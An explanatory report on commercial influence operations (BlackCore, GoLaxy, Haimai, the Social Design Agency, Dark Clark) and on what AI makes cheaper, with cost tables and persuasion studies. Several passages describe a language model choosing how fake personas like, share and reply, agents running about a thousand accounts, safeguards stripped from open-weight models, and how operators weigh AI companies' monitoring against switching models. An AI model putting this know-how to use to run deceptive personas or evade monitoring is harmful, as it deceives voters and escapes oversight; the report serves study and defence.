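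Separately, Viginum found 48 Facebook accounts with Portuguese names that promoted the Angolan government and the ruling party, the MPLA. Several details connected them to the French avatars. The "Carlos Fernandes" account had previously been named "Alex Dupuis", and some of the accounts commented in French under official Angolan announcements, which looks like a translation mistake. Two accounts from the French operation, by then renamed and listing locations in Israel, had liked posts by the pro-MPLA accounts. These links are stronger evidence of a common operator than the Scottish comments are.

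The Citizen Lab could not directly confirm that the training took place, or establish who taught or attended it. It judged the programme highly likely because an internal report matched real accounts and pages. The researchers could not reach BlackCore for comment.

When a firm runs the accounts itself, the operation depends on the firm, and exposure can end it. Under a training contract, officials learn to run avatars themselves, so their government can continue without a foreign contractor, and later operations need not cross a border.

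### Which decisions did the model take?

Much of the work BlackCore automated was routine. One tool on servers linked to BlackCore used a language model to turn a request into search terms, then searched for matching Facebook groups. A person still had to decide whom to influence and why. Viginum believes another tool, the "Avatar Data Generator", managed avatars, but it infers this from little more than a login page and the page's title.

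The operators were also testing automatic reactions. A Facebook page that seemed to exist only for that purpose carried posts labelled with an action and a date, such as "react 1 30-10". In October 2025, 39 accounts with Vietnamese-looking profiles posted comments linking to the revived Forsane Alizza site under a French far-right politician's post, all within 14 minutes. Eight of them also reposted the same item on their own profiles that day, which Viginum thinks may have been another test.

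BlackCore may have gone further by using AI to write large numbers of comments suited to each post. Meta's August report described an Israeli network that did this, and Antipov reports that the Citizen Lab thinks it was probably BlackCore. In what the network's operators called the "Mother-Child" method, supporting accounts created activity around the main posts to extend their reach. Viginum says BlackCore's website claimed control of 1,600 avatars across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, while Antipov says the firm claimed several thousand. The commenting and sharing accounts that Viginum counted on Facebook in France and Angola total a little over 200. The firm could well have had others, but it also had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

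*Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives a clearer example of a model making decisions. It describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Like STOIC, the service used a language model to write, but it also had Claude read real users' posts and decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore them. Claude based these choices on the persona's political profile and the client's aims. It then wrote replies in the persona's voice and language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

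The people running the service still chose the clients, set the aims and defined the personas. They gave a model the minute-by-minute work of running an account, which an earlier firm would have given to junior staff. At Team Jorge, according to an associate, one operator looked after 300 profiles. When a model chooses what each profile does next, the number of accounts a firm can run depends less on how many staff it can hire.

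The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the service was aiming for steady, long-term engagement instead. Anthropic did not publicly identify the firm or its clients. The themes resembled those of state-linked campaigns, though Anthropic could not confirm that any state was involved.

By September 2026, AI was reportedly doing still more of the work. *"Especially Disturbing and Dangerous"* (Adelson, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, summarises a New York Times investigation into campaigns that ran almost without people. AI agents, programs that can operate apps and carry out multi-step tasks, opened fake accounts, wrote posts and replied to users. Iran and China were running such campaigns, and a company in Tel Aviv had used agents to control about a thousand accounts that joined discussions about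 an election. The operators used open-weight models from China and had removed the safeguards.

Meta had said a month earlier that it had not yet seen agents deployed extensively at scale. The two reports are compatible, because a thousand accounts is few for a company that removed a fraud network of more than 500,000 in the same period. Anthropic could describe its case in detail because the service ran on Anthropic's own systems. Open-weight models leave their developers no such record, so outsiders may know least about the most automated operations.

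### A firm without a company

BlackCore had a website, a LinkedIn page and a sales pitch aimed at governments, but Viginum did not find it in Israel's company register. Its web domain was registered on 22 August 2025. Its only LinkedIn post drew 32 reactions, all from a network of apparently fake accounts, so the firm seems to have used its own product to advertise itself. The website and LinkedIn page disappeared after press reports in May 2026.

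The companies connected to it are easier to find. The Avatar Data Generator's login page credited Galacticos AI, an Israeli company, in its title. A version of the same tool appeared under the web domain of Iron Mind, a software company registered in Sweden on 30 October 2025. Both companies legally exist. These links don't show that either company took part in the French operation, since a developer can build a tool without knowing how the customer will use it. Viginum could not tell which company had done what because of the network's size.

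Iron Mind's Swedish registration still matters because it gives the company a registered address in another EU country, whose authorities can ask it who used its software. France cannot compel answers from an unregistered name, and it had to ask Israel for help in finding the client. Iron Mind might know nothing about the client, but investigators could start by asking it.

The three best-documented operations fit the five-country example as follows.

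| Place in the example | France | Scotland | Angola |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: client | Unknown | Unknown | Very probably the government |
| B: firm | Probably BlackCore, in Israel | BlackCore suspected | Very probably BlackCore |
| C: AI company | Google for some images, unknown for text | Unknown | Unknown |
| D: suppliers | Sellers of accounts, a press-release service, people to put up flyers | Possibly a seller of comments | Unknown |
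| E: target state | France | United Kingdom | Angola |

In the invented contract, the firm was based in one country and had a legal identity there. In France, B is a trading name with technical links to companies in two countries. D is also hard to locate, because online marketplaces let a buyer hire people without either side knowing where the other is.

Row A has empty places even though there are clues about the client. Nine of the last 13 followers of the fake blog's X account belonged to a group that did little except repost ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation, and a campaign ELNET had launched. These reposts do not establish that ELNET or someone close to it was the client, because fake accounts need something to post between jobs, and reposting a real organisation is free and requires no permission.

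Row A has an answer for Angola, but A and E are the same country, so the target state's authorities answer to the likely client. Israel, as the home state, is the only other country with an obvious claim to act, but the people deceived were not Israelis.

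## Why do governments outsource influence work, and to whom?

A government that cannot run avatars itself can pay to learn how, as Angola's very probably did with BlackCore. Russia and China have large propaganda and intelligence services but still use contractors. Company papers, procurement records and leaks suggest that they do so for deniability, scarce skills and speed. The evidence that budget rules matter is weaker. The same papers also show the drawbacks of contractors, who exaggerate their results, lose their files and serve other customers.

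### China's market for watching public opinion

China's contractors built their businesses by serving domestic customers. The Communist Party treats online anger as a threat to its rule, and a scandal that isn't contained can damage an official's career. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to such scandals. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus came to rely on companies that monitor social media and warn them of emerging scandals, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund. These buyers needed to respond quickly, and a hospital could hardly build its own warning system.

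Some firms also sell tools for steering the discussion. "Army Dog", a product of the Beijing company Zhongke Dianji, lets an administrator give commenters tasks and talking points, time their posts and track their work. The party has many commenters, since the Communist Youth League alone organises 20 million part-time volunteers. But people who can write well in foreign languages are scarce, and Ohlberg argues that language models are therefore especially significant for campaigns abroad.

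Even authorities in small cities want their suppliers to cover Western platforms, because Chinese citizens and emigrants post there too. Some also want control of thousands of fake accounts. Military and intelligence units instead aim to shape opinion in rival countries. They rarely disclose what they buy, but one large supplier, TRS, names the Ministry of State Security among its customers.

The evidence that budget rules lead governments to outsource is indirect. Chinese agencies spread their contracts over many vendors, often local ones, and state research institutes earn money by selling their inventions through companies. Neither practice proves that officials chose contractors to get around limits on staff or spending, though buying a service may well be easier than hiring permanent staff.

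### What GoLaxy built and what it promised

GoLaxy sells to the high end of this market. It grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its chairman is also deputy director of the academy's computing institute. The company claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026).

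The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at the institute, a link to a large collection of PDFs in Mandarin. They were GoLaxy's internal documents, which Vanderbilt archived. Although Chinese intelligence units can keep their own purchases secret, they could not stop a supplier's files from getting out.

GoLaxy had profiles of more than 2,000 American political and thought leaders, and there was evidence that it monitored thousands of right-wing influencers and journalists, according to GovCon Exec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns*. To make its avatars hard to link to one another, it designed each one to post from a single device with a stable internet address and keep to one time zone. Ohlberg explains that the platforms' detection forced GoLaxy away from bulk automation and towards this more careful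 method, which takes more effort to expand. BlackCore's avatars were much cruder and often commented within the same minute as one another.

GoLaxy made larger promises about its Smart Propaganda System, or "GoPro". The company said publicly that it gathered data and analysed sentiment. But it privately claimed that it could target individual internet users and reshape opinion for the Chinese government, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* describes GoLaxy using GoPro and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to create fake profiles and spread messages rapidly.

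In practice GoLaxy had made much less progress. It was still experimenting with systems that post, repost and like without human help, and Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in its files were at an early stage. It struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) quotes researchers who warned that advanced AI tools could quickly shape opinion on a massive scale without detection. The papers contain little evidence that GoLaxy could do this on Western platforms, though the warning fairly describes what it hoped to sell.

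Whether GoLaxy ran the campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan that the papers describe is also disputed. GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had not built a bot network or worked on any election. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on American officials. That last denial doesn't rule out profiling them, because a company could compile 2,000 profiles from public posts. The papers can't prove that GoLaxy ran the campaigns, since a firm seeking state contracts has good reason to exaggerate its experience.

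### Haimai's fake local newspapers

Haimai is a public relations firm in Shenzhen that places promotional articles on foreign websites for a fee. The Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) linked it to a network of at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries, with names such as Eiffel Post and Sevilla Times. South Korea had 17 of them, and Japan and Russia had 15 each.

The sites copied articles from real local media and published large numbers of press releases, many about cryptocurrency. They mixed in stories from Chinese state media, conspiracy theories about American biological experiments, and personal attacks on Beijing's critics. The operators routinely deleted the attacks later, which made the campaign harder to trace.

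South Korea's cyber security agency had already named Haimai, mainly because the firm offered to sell space on the sites. The Citizen Lab did not consider that enough, since at least three other companies were selling space on them too. It found better evidence in the code of the two oldest sites, which contained the same Google advertising identifier as Haimai's website. Each identifier belongs to one advertising account, so it ties the sites to the firm.

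The identifier does not show whether there was a client. The Citizen Lab saw the network as an example of the Chinese government using private firms to keep "a thin veil of plausible deniability", but it published no contract or record of payment. Haimai could have copied state media articles without being asked. The attacks on individual critics had no obvious commercial value, so they are stronger evidence that someone in the Chinese state was a client.

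Any such customer had bought space on a network it did not control. The attacks appeared beside cryptocurrency advertisements, usually in English, even on sites for Italian or Dutch readers. Some of the English-language sites had about 50 visitors a day, and most of the others had too few to appear in a traffic database. Some sites had gone blank by April 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *Examining fake news sites generating Chinese propaganda*. The article also mentions attempts to influence search engine recommendations, a service that would not require regular readers.

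### A contractor that reports to the Kremlin

The link between client and contractor is much better documented for the Social Design Agency (SDA), one of the Russian companies behind the Doppelganger campaign. Since 2022 the campaign has cloned the websites of newspapers such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel, published invented articles on the copies and promoted them with advertisements and fake accounts. When the United States seized 32 of the campaign's web domains in September 2024, it released an FBI affidavit with SDA planning papers and notes of meetings with Kremlin officials, including Sergei Kiriyenko, Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff.

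The planning papers resemble a consultancy's proposals. The "Good Old USA Project" listed target audiences including swing-state voters, Hispanic Americans, American Jews and gamers. One of its goals was to raise to 51% the share of Americans who thought their country was doing too much for Ukraine. SDA also kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries.

Less is publicly known about the money. Meta found that the operators of the first Doppelganger network it removed, in 2022, had spent about $105,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads. That figure does not measure what the Kremlin paid SDA.

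Journalists in Estonia and Germany later obtained internal SDA files, in which the company credited itself with 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. The figure counts comments whether or not anyone read them. Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation who studied the files, found that SDA also presented Western exposés of its work as evidence of success. The Kremlin had few ways to check such claims. SDA reported what it could count because American opinion on Ukraine could reach or miss the 51% target for reasons unrelated to its work.

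More Russian documents, this time about AI, leaked in 2026. In *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook*, Siskind (2026) argues that Russia, China and Iran share a playbook for corrupting Western elections. Siskind writes for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on all three governments. Even if their methods are similar, Russia and China buy them differently. SDA took its direction from the Kremlin, while most of the Chinese firms depend on domestic monitoring contracts. The Russian blueprint is also only a plan and, like GoLaxy's papers, should not be taken as proof of a working system.

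### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one operation from Russia and one from Iran. The operators in both cases hid behind seemingly independent organisations or journalists and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It appears to have used an invented leader, Mia Clark, to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. The centre's local employees did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI was convinced that the operators ran the centre partly because they had discussed wages, hiring and firing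 in reports they wrote with ChatGPT. Six weeks earlier, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI had exposed accounts promoting another self-described expert body, the Israel-based International Burke Institute.

Dark Clark's operators mainly used the models to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). However, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they did produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

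The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. The Peruvian and Polish press covered the story, and some articles included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

The reports to the superior are useful evidence, but their writers took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A language model makes it easier to write a polished report but doesn't make the report true. Using one also lets the AI company see the operation's paperwork. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that the case provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

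It is unknown whether a contractor ran Dark Clark. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, also known as La Compañía, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence work of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. OpenAI saw signs of a connection but did not attribute the operation to Politology. Reports to a superior could come from a contractor writing to its client or an employee writing to a manager.

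A contractor is more likely to have been involved in the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, though this too is unconfirmed. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify one, and no client is known. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors from seven invented journalists. Around a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted little attention.

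OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 out of 6 and the Iranian articles 4. The ratings come from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which sorts operations by how far they spread:

1. One community on one platform.
2. One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. Several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside the platforms.
5. Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people.
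6. A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence.

Ben Nimmo later joined OpenAI. The company had never before rated an operation it disrupted as high as category 5. The Polish politician's reaction is the kind of amplification that category 5 describes. Bogus Bylines reached category 4 by getting its articles into real publications, though its comments reached only category 2.

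The scale records the furthest point an operation reached, so one successful hoax can earn a high rating for a campaign that otherwise failed. It does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but has limits for those that don't. An article meant for a few hundred foreign policy specialists could achieve its purpose and still get a low rating.

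### Demand in Africa

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024) documented 189 campaigns in at least 39 countries, nearly four times as many as in its 2022 survey. Foreign states sponsored nearly 60% of them. Russia sponsored 80, and the other main state sponsors were China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The centre regards 189 as an undercount, though closer attention from researchers may explain part of the increase. The centre belongs to the US Defense Department, which has its own interest in how Africans see Russia and China.

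The map classifies campaigns by sponsor but does not count how many a hired firm carried out. The centre notes only that some sponsors of election campaigns employ mercenary teams, and cites reports that Team Jorge worked to disrupt more than 20 African elections. In East Africa, over 60% of the campaigns originated inside the target country, so the client and the audience were both domestic, though any hired firm could have been foreign.

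The most extreme case of a state losing control of a contractor is Russia's experience with Wagner in Africa. Wagner had direct links to about half of the Russian campaigns on the map. In June 2023 its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led an armed mutiny against Russia's military leadership, and he died in a plane crash two months later. Moscow then brought part of the business closer to the state, as new organisations, including a news agency connected to the Russian intelligence services, began to absorb Wagner's influence work.

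Other Russian work in Africa still looks commercial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation that promoted the news brand Newstop Africa and also made advertisements for what looked like Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling businesses. An intelligence service would have little reason to advertise gambling, and OpenAI thought the mixture was consistent with a firm that sold both covert influence and ordinary advertising.

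More recent cases involve very small suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) describes three of them. A Malian consultant was building a surveillance system for the state intelligence agency. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used AI to write stories for a daily radio broadcast and to forge government documents. In Kenya, one person produced fake grassroots posts in batches of exactly 50 ahead of the 2027 election. A politician who can hire such a person locally has less need for a foreign firm.

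## What does AI make cheaper, and do the campaigns persuade?

The Kenyan operator who produced fake grassroots posts in batches of 50 could work alone because a language model wrote them. An influence-for-hire firm also has to pay to obtain and maintain accounts, get its material seen and find clients. AI has made some of this work almost free but has barely changed the cost of the rest.

### Splitting the bill

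A firm spends money on writing, translation, images, accounts, staff, distribution and winning clients. It writes posts, comments and articles, and translates them for audiences abroad. The images include avatars' faces, logos and video. Accounts need phone verification and proxies, and older accounts with a posting history cost extra. Staff plan the campaign and supervise the avatars. To distribute its content, the firm buys advertisements and placement on news sites, and pays influencers. To win clients, it pays for pitches, travel and middlemen's commissions.

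Suppose writing and translation take 40% of an operation's budget and AI cuts their cost by 95%. The total cost then falls by 38% (0.40 × 0.95), so an operation that used to cost $100,000 now costs $62,000. Only $2,000 of the new total goes to writing and translation, so even with a perfect, free model, a newcomer would still need $60,000 for everything else.

AI also helps with images and with supervising avatars. The last column below assumes that AI cuts image costs by 80% and staff costs by half.

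| Cost | Before AI | AI cuts writing and translation | AI also cuts images and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $30,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Translation | $10,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Images and video | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Accounts | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff | $15,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Distribution | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Winning clients | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
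| Total | $100,000 | $62,000 | $50,500 |

All these figures are illustrative. If writing and translation made up only 15% of the budget, the same 95% cut would reduce the total by about 14%. In the last column, accounts, distribution and winning clients make up nearly four-fifths of the remaining cost. AI reduces these costs least because the people selling SIM cards, advertisements and introductions to ministers charge as much as they can get.

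A client may also spend the savings on more campaigns. At $62,000 each, $1 million buys 16 campaigns instead of 10, although the extra six are worth little if nobody sees them.

### The price of a post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much propagandists could save by using AI to write posts. Press reports on Russian troll farms gave wages of about $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and quotas of roughly five to 25 posts an hour. From these ranges, Musser estimated that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average. The computing cost of an AI-written post was between $0.0006 and $0.024.

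Musser assumed that in most campaigns a person would still check the model's drafts. Using the model then saves money when

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, so the right-hand side is the cost of a human-written post. The left-hand side is the cost of a usable AI post, where *α* is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post, *IC* is the computing cost of a draft, and *p* is the share of drafts good enough to use. If a worker can check five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, and half of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 20 cents, 55% less than a human-written one.

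Nobody had measured *α* for propaganda, so Musser tried values from 2 to 10. On average, using the model would save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three-quarters were usable, the operator would save over 67%, or more than $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts.

Musser's highest estimate was a saving of about 70%, less than the 95% in the worked sum, because the operator still pays someone to check the posts. Cutting writing and translation costs by 70% would reduce the whole budget by 28%. To save 95%, a firm must publish most posts unchecked, which Musser thought few campaigns would do with the models of 2023. By 2025, the commercial service that had Claude decide how each persona should respond had moved much closer to unchecked posting.

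Musser also modelled what happens when an AI company monitors its users and closes accounts used for propaganda. Each closure costs the operator half an hour to two hours of work, worth about $7 on average. Monitoring makes little difference if the company catches fewer than one output in a thousand, but if it catches one in ten, the operator does better to go back to human writers. An operator with a good enough open-weight model can switch to that, however, so monitoring raises costs by no more than the extra cost of using the open-weight model.

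The estimate covers only content, and Musser warned that accounts and distribution could cost some operations more than content does. Prices from the period support this. The contractors that Recorded Future hired in 2019 priced a social media post at $8. If the writing cost the contractor 44 cents, it accounted for about 5% of the price. The comparison is rough, since the contractors' wages and posts may have differed from those at the troll farms, but it suggests that clients were mostly paying for something other than the writing.

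### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation that switched to AI partway through in *Generative propaganda*. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence network. Until September 2023 it copied articles, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and often replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles. The researchers could date the switch because the model's notes appeared in the published text, including a disclaimer that one article's views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

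Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Wack and colleagues chose the busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so using those months would have exaggerated the gain. The range of topics also widened, with entropy, a standard measure of variety, rising from 0.29 to 0.45. The operators could now have the model rewrite a neutral or Russian-language report with the slant they wanted. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

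The researchers did not know what the site spent. The site can't have saved much on writing, because copying other people's articles had cost almost nothing. AI gave the operators text that looked original and a much wider choice of sources. The operators may also have changed other things in September, such as staffing, so AI might not explain the whole increase.

To test whether quality fell as the operators more than doubled their output, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had 880 American adults read and rate them. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

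### Languages, video and variety

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) is based on 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India about how they had seen AI used, conducted around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan, the researchers interviewed only people who try to counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers and officials, so their account of operators' methods there is second-hand. In India, they also interviewed people who make political content, such as consultants, influencers and advertisers.

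Most had expected many deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of candidates) but saw relatively few. Creators in India often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble. The researchers found that AI helped with less dramatic tasks, namely working in other languages, turning text into video, and avoiding detection.

Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant from northern India, said local staff used ChatGPT on their phones to translate messages into broken but understandable English. This let Shrivastav take on work anywhere in the country, although the models were still weak in many of India's smaller languages. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters into traditional ones used to expose influence operations, and AI now helps operators avoid these mistakes.

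Language models make it easier to enter foreign markets, by more than the saving on a translator's fee would suggest. A firm used to need a native speaker it could trust before it could bid for a contract in another country. With a language model, even the Chinese firms that Ohlberg found short of such writers can at least start.

Watchers of Indian social media spot a paid campaign when many accounts post the same caption. An influencer explained that ChatGPT helped with hashtag posts by varying the captions more than a hired writer would. People still did the posting because their labour was cheap. AI may therefore replace fewer workers where wages are low, and many account sellers and freelancers work in such places.

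Some campaigns avoid fake accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes apps that send real supporters a message to post under their own names, with AI writing a different version for each. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Each extra version costs almost nothing, but the campaign needs willing supporters, so this model probably suits a political party better than a foreign ministry.

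### Accounts are cheap, but good ones cost more

Fake accounts were cheap even without AI. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that tracks the daily price of the phone verification a new account needs, across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification requirements.

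A successful verification costs more than the list price because some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Platforms now block many virtual numbers, but they can't easily tell a seller's physical SIM from an ordinary customer's.

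Dek and colleagues also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The increases probably reflect demand from influence operations, though ordinary campaigners and fraudsters may also want accounts at election time. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can pass as a user in another, so the firm in the five-country example can buy its Facebook accounts in D and use them on voters in E.

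Accounts that platforms trust are far more expensive. In *SecuritySnack*, the security company DomainTools described a shop selling Google advertising accounts in good standing for £5 to €300. Buyers also can't be sure what they are getting. One person told Daepp and colleagues that she had hired accounts to comment on her behalf, then discovered that they had previously posted for the party she opposed.

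Platforms do not remove fake accounts quickly enough to make them scarce. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga that advises NATO on communications, tested this by buying fake engagement and reported the results in 2024. Most platforms struggled to remove the accounts that supplied it. X did relatively well, removing half of those the researchers had identified.

The range of services on sale may have grown. In an earlier survey, NATO StratCom COE found no market for advanced influence operations on the dark web, where prices were higher than on the open web. Sellers could advertise openly, so they had little reason to hide. Gouliev found separate services across more than 40 marketplaces in 2026, and these services use the same technical infrastructure as cybercrime. Arroyo and colleagues argue that such ready-made kits let people without technical skill or an organisation run complex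 operations. Firms gain the most if they already have a client and need only the means to serve one.

### How much can run without staff?

Before AI, large influence operations needed many paid staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at the peak of its work on the 2016 American election. That is only two or three items per person a week, far below the quotas in Musser's sources. Many of the 400 may have done other work, or the count may omit much of what they wrote.

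Small language models that run on a good home computer can now do much of the work of producing propaganda. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave four models eight political personas and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions. The models kept to their personas well, and the choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. When they had to answer a counter-argument, they held to their ideology more strongly and became more extreme. One of the four models scored all the replies, so the test shows that software can produce and grade propaganda without people, but not that people would find it convincing. Olejnik points out that a persona this consistent may be easier to detect.

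A firm can also remove a model's safeguards. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tested eight models with adversarial prompts to see how often they would produce misinformation. The rate was 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% for an open-weight model with its safety training deliberately removed. Several of these models are now old, but anyone with a copy of the stripped model can keep using it unchanged.

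AI agents can also open the accounts, as they did for Iran and China in 2026. This saves the hours staff would spend on registration forms, but the platform can still require a phone number. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described those campaigns as crude.

### Persuasion in experiments

People who read AI-written propaganda in an experiment tend to agree with it more. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans articles by foreign propagandists and articles by GPT-3. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and sometimes as persuasive as the propagandists' articles when a fluent English speaker edited the instructions or picked the best results. Wack and colleagues later found much the same with articles that a real operation had published.

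Chatbots can do more than articles because they can respond to the reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a large experiment on this. According to Olejnik's summary, extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o in several settings, and sometimes more so. Conversations packed with information worked best, and greater persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. The most persuasive model available to an influence firm may therefore be one that no AI company can switch off.

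A firm's effect on an electorate depends on how many people its message reaches as well as how strongly it affects each of them. If a conversation with one of these models shifts opinion by an average of five percentage points, and a firm holds such conversations with 1% of voters, opinion across the electorate shifts by 0.05 points. Experiments alone therefore don't show that firms can move elections, because researchers supply the audience that a firm would have to find for itself.

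Most of the operations that investigators have exposed did badly at reaching an audience. The main website of the French operation that Viginum calls Rokh Solis drew only a handful of shares, and OpenAI had never given an operation it disrupted a rating as high as Dark Clark's. CREST's *Disinformation*, a summary of research on the 2024 elections from a British security research centre, concludes that very few Americans are directly exposed to influence operations. Any effect the operations have in the United States must therefore come mainly by some route other than direct exposure.

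### From a conversation to a feed

Even people a firm does reach may react differently from participants in an experiment. Someone who has agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot reads its replies and answers them, while someone scrolling through a feed may give a post a second or two, surrounded by posts that say the opposite. A short comment also has no room for the dense information that made the chatbots persuasive, and its writer usually knows little about why a particular reader disagrees.

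Olejnik cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, an unattributed field report on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. It found AI-written comments more persuasive than people's, especially when the AI tailored them to the reader. These were real discussions, but people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the result may not hold for voters in a Facebook group about local politics.

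*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds these steps into a simulation of influence campaigns with up to 100,000 AI agents. A post must appear in a simulated civilian's feed, and the civilian must then encounter and interpret it, before it can change the civilian's opinion. The software is useful for comparing assumptions about how a campaign spreads, but its designers say that it does not estimate real-world persuasion.

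One advantage of a feed over a conversation is that many accounts can say the same thing. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, a 2025 experiment, compared AI-reworded messages with the older method of copying and pasting one text. According to Daepp and colleagues' account of the results, people were significantly more likely to take the reworded messages as a sign of real public agreement. Believing that others hold a view may make people readier to voice it or less willing to oppose it, even if they don't adopt it themselves.

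Firms could also hold conversations in the feed, as the service that used Claude did when its personas replied to real users. Nobody has published a measurement of whether those replies changed anyone's mind, so we can't tell from the chatbot experiments how well such a service works.

### Doubts about the effects

DiResta, who has long studied online propaganda, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but thinks it is still an open question whether they influence public opinion. CREST takes a similar view. It found little direct evidence of effects, and notes that research on political persuasion points to small, short-lived changes at most, mainly on issues that get less attention.

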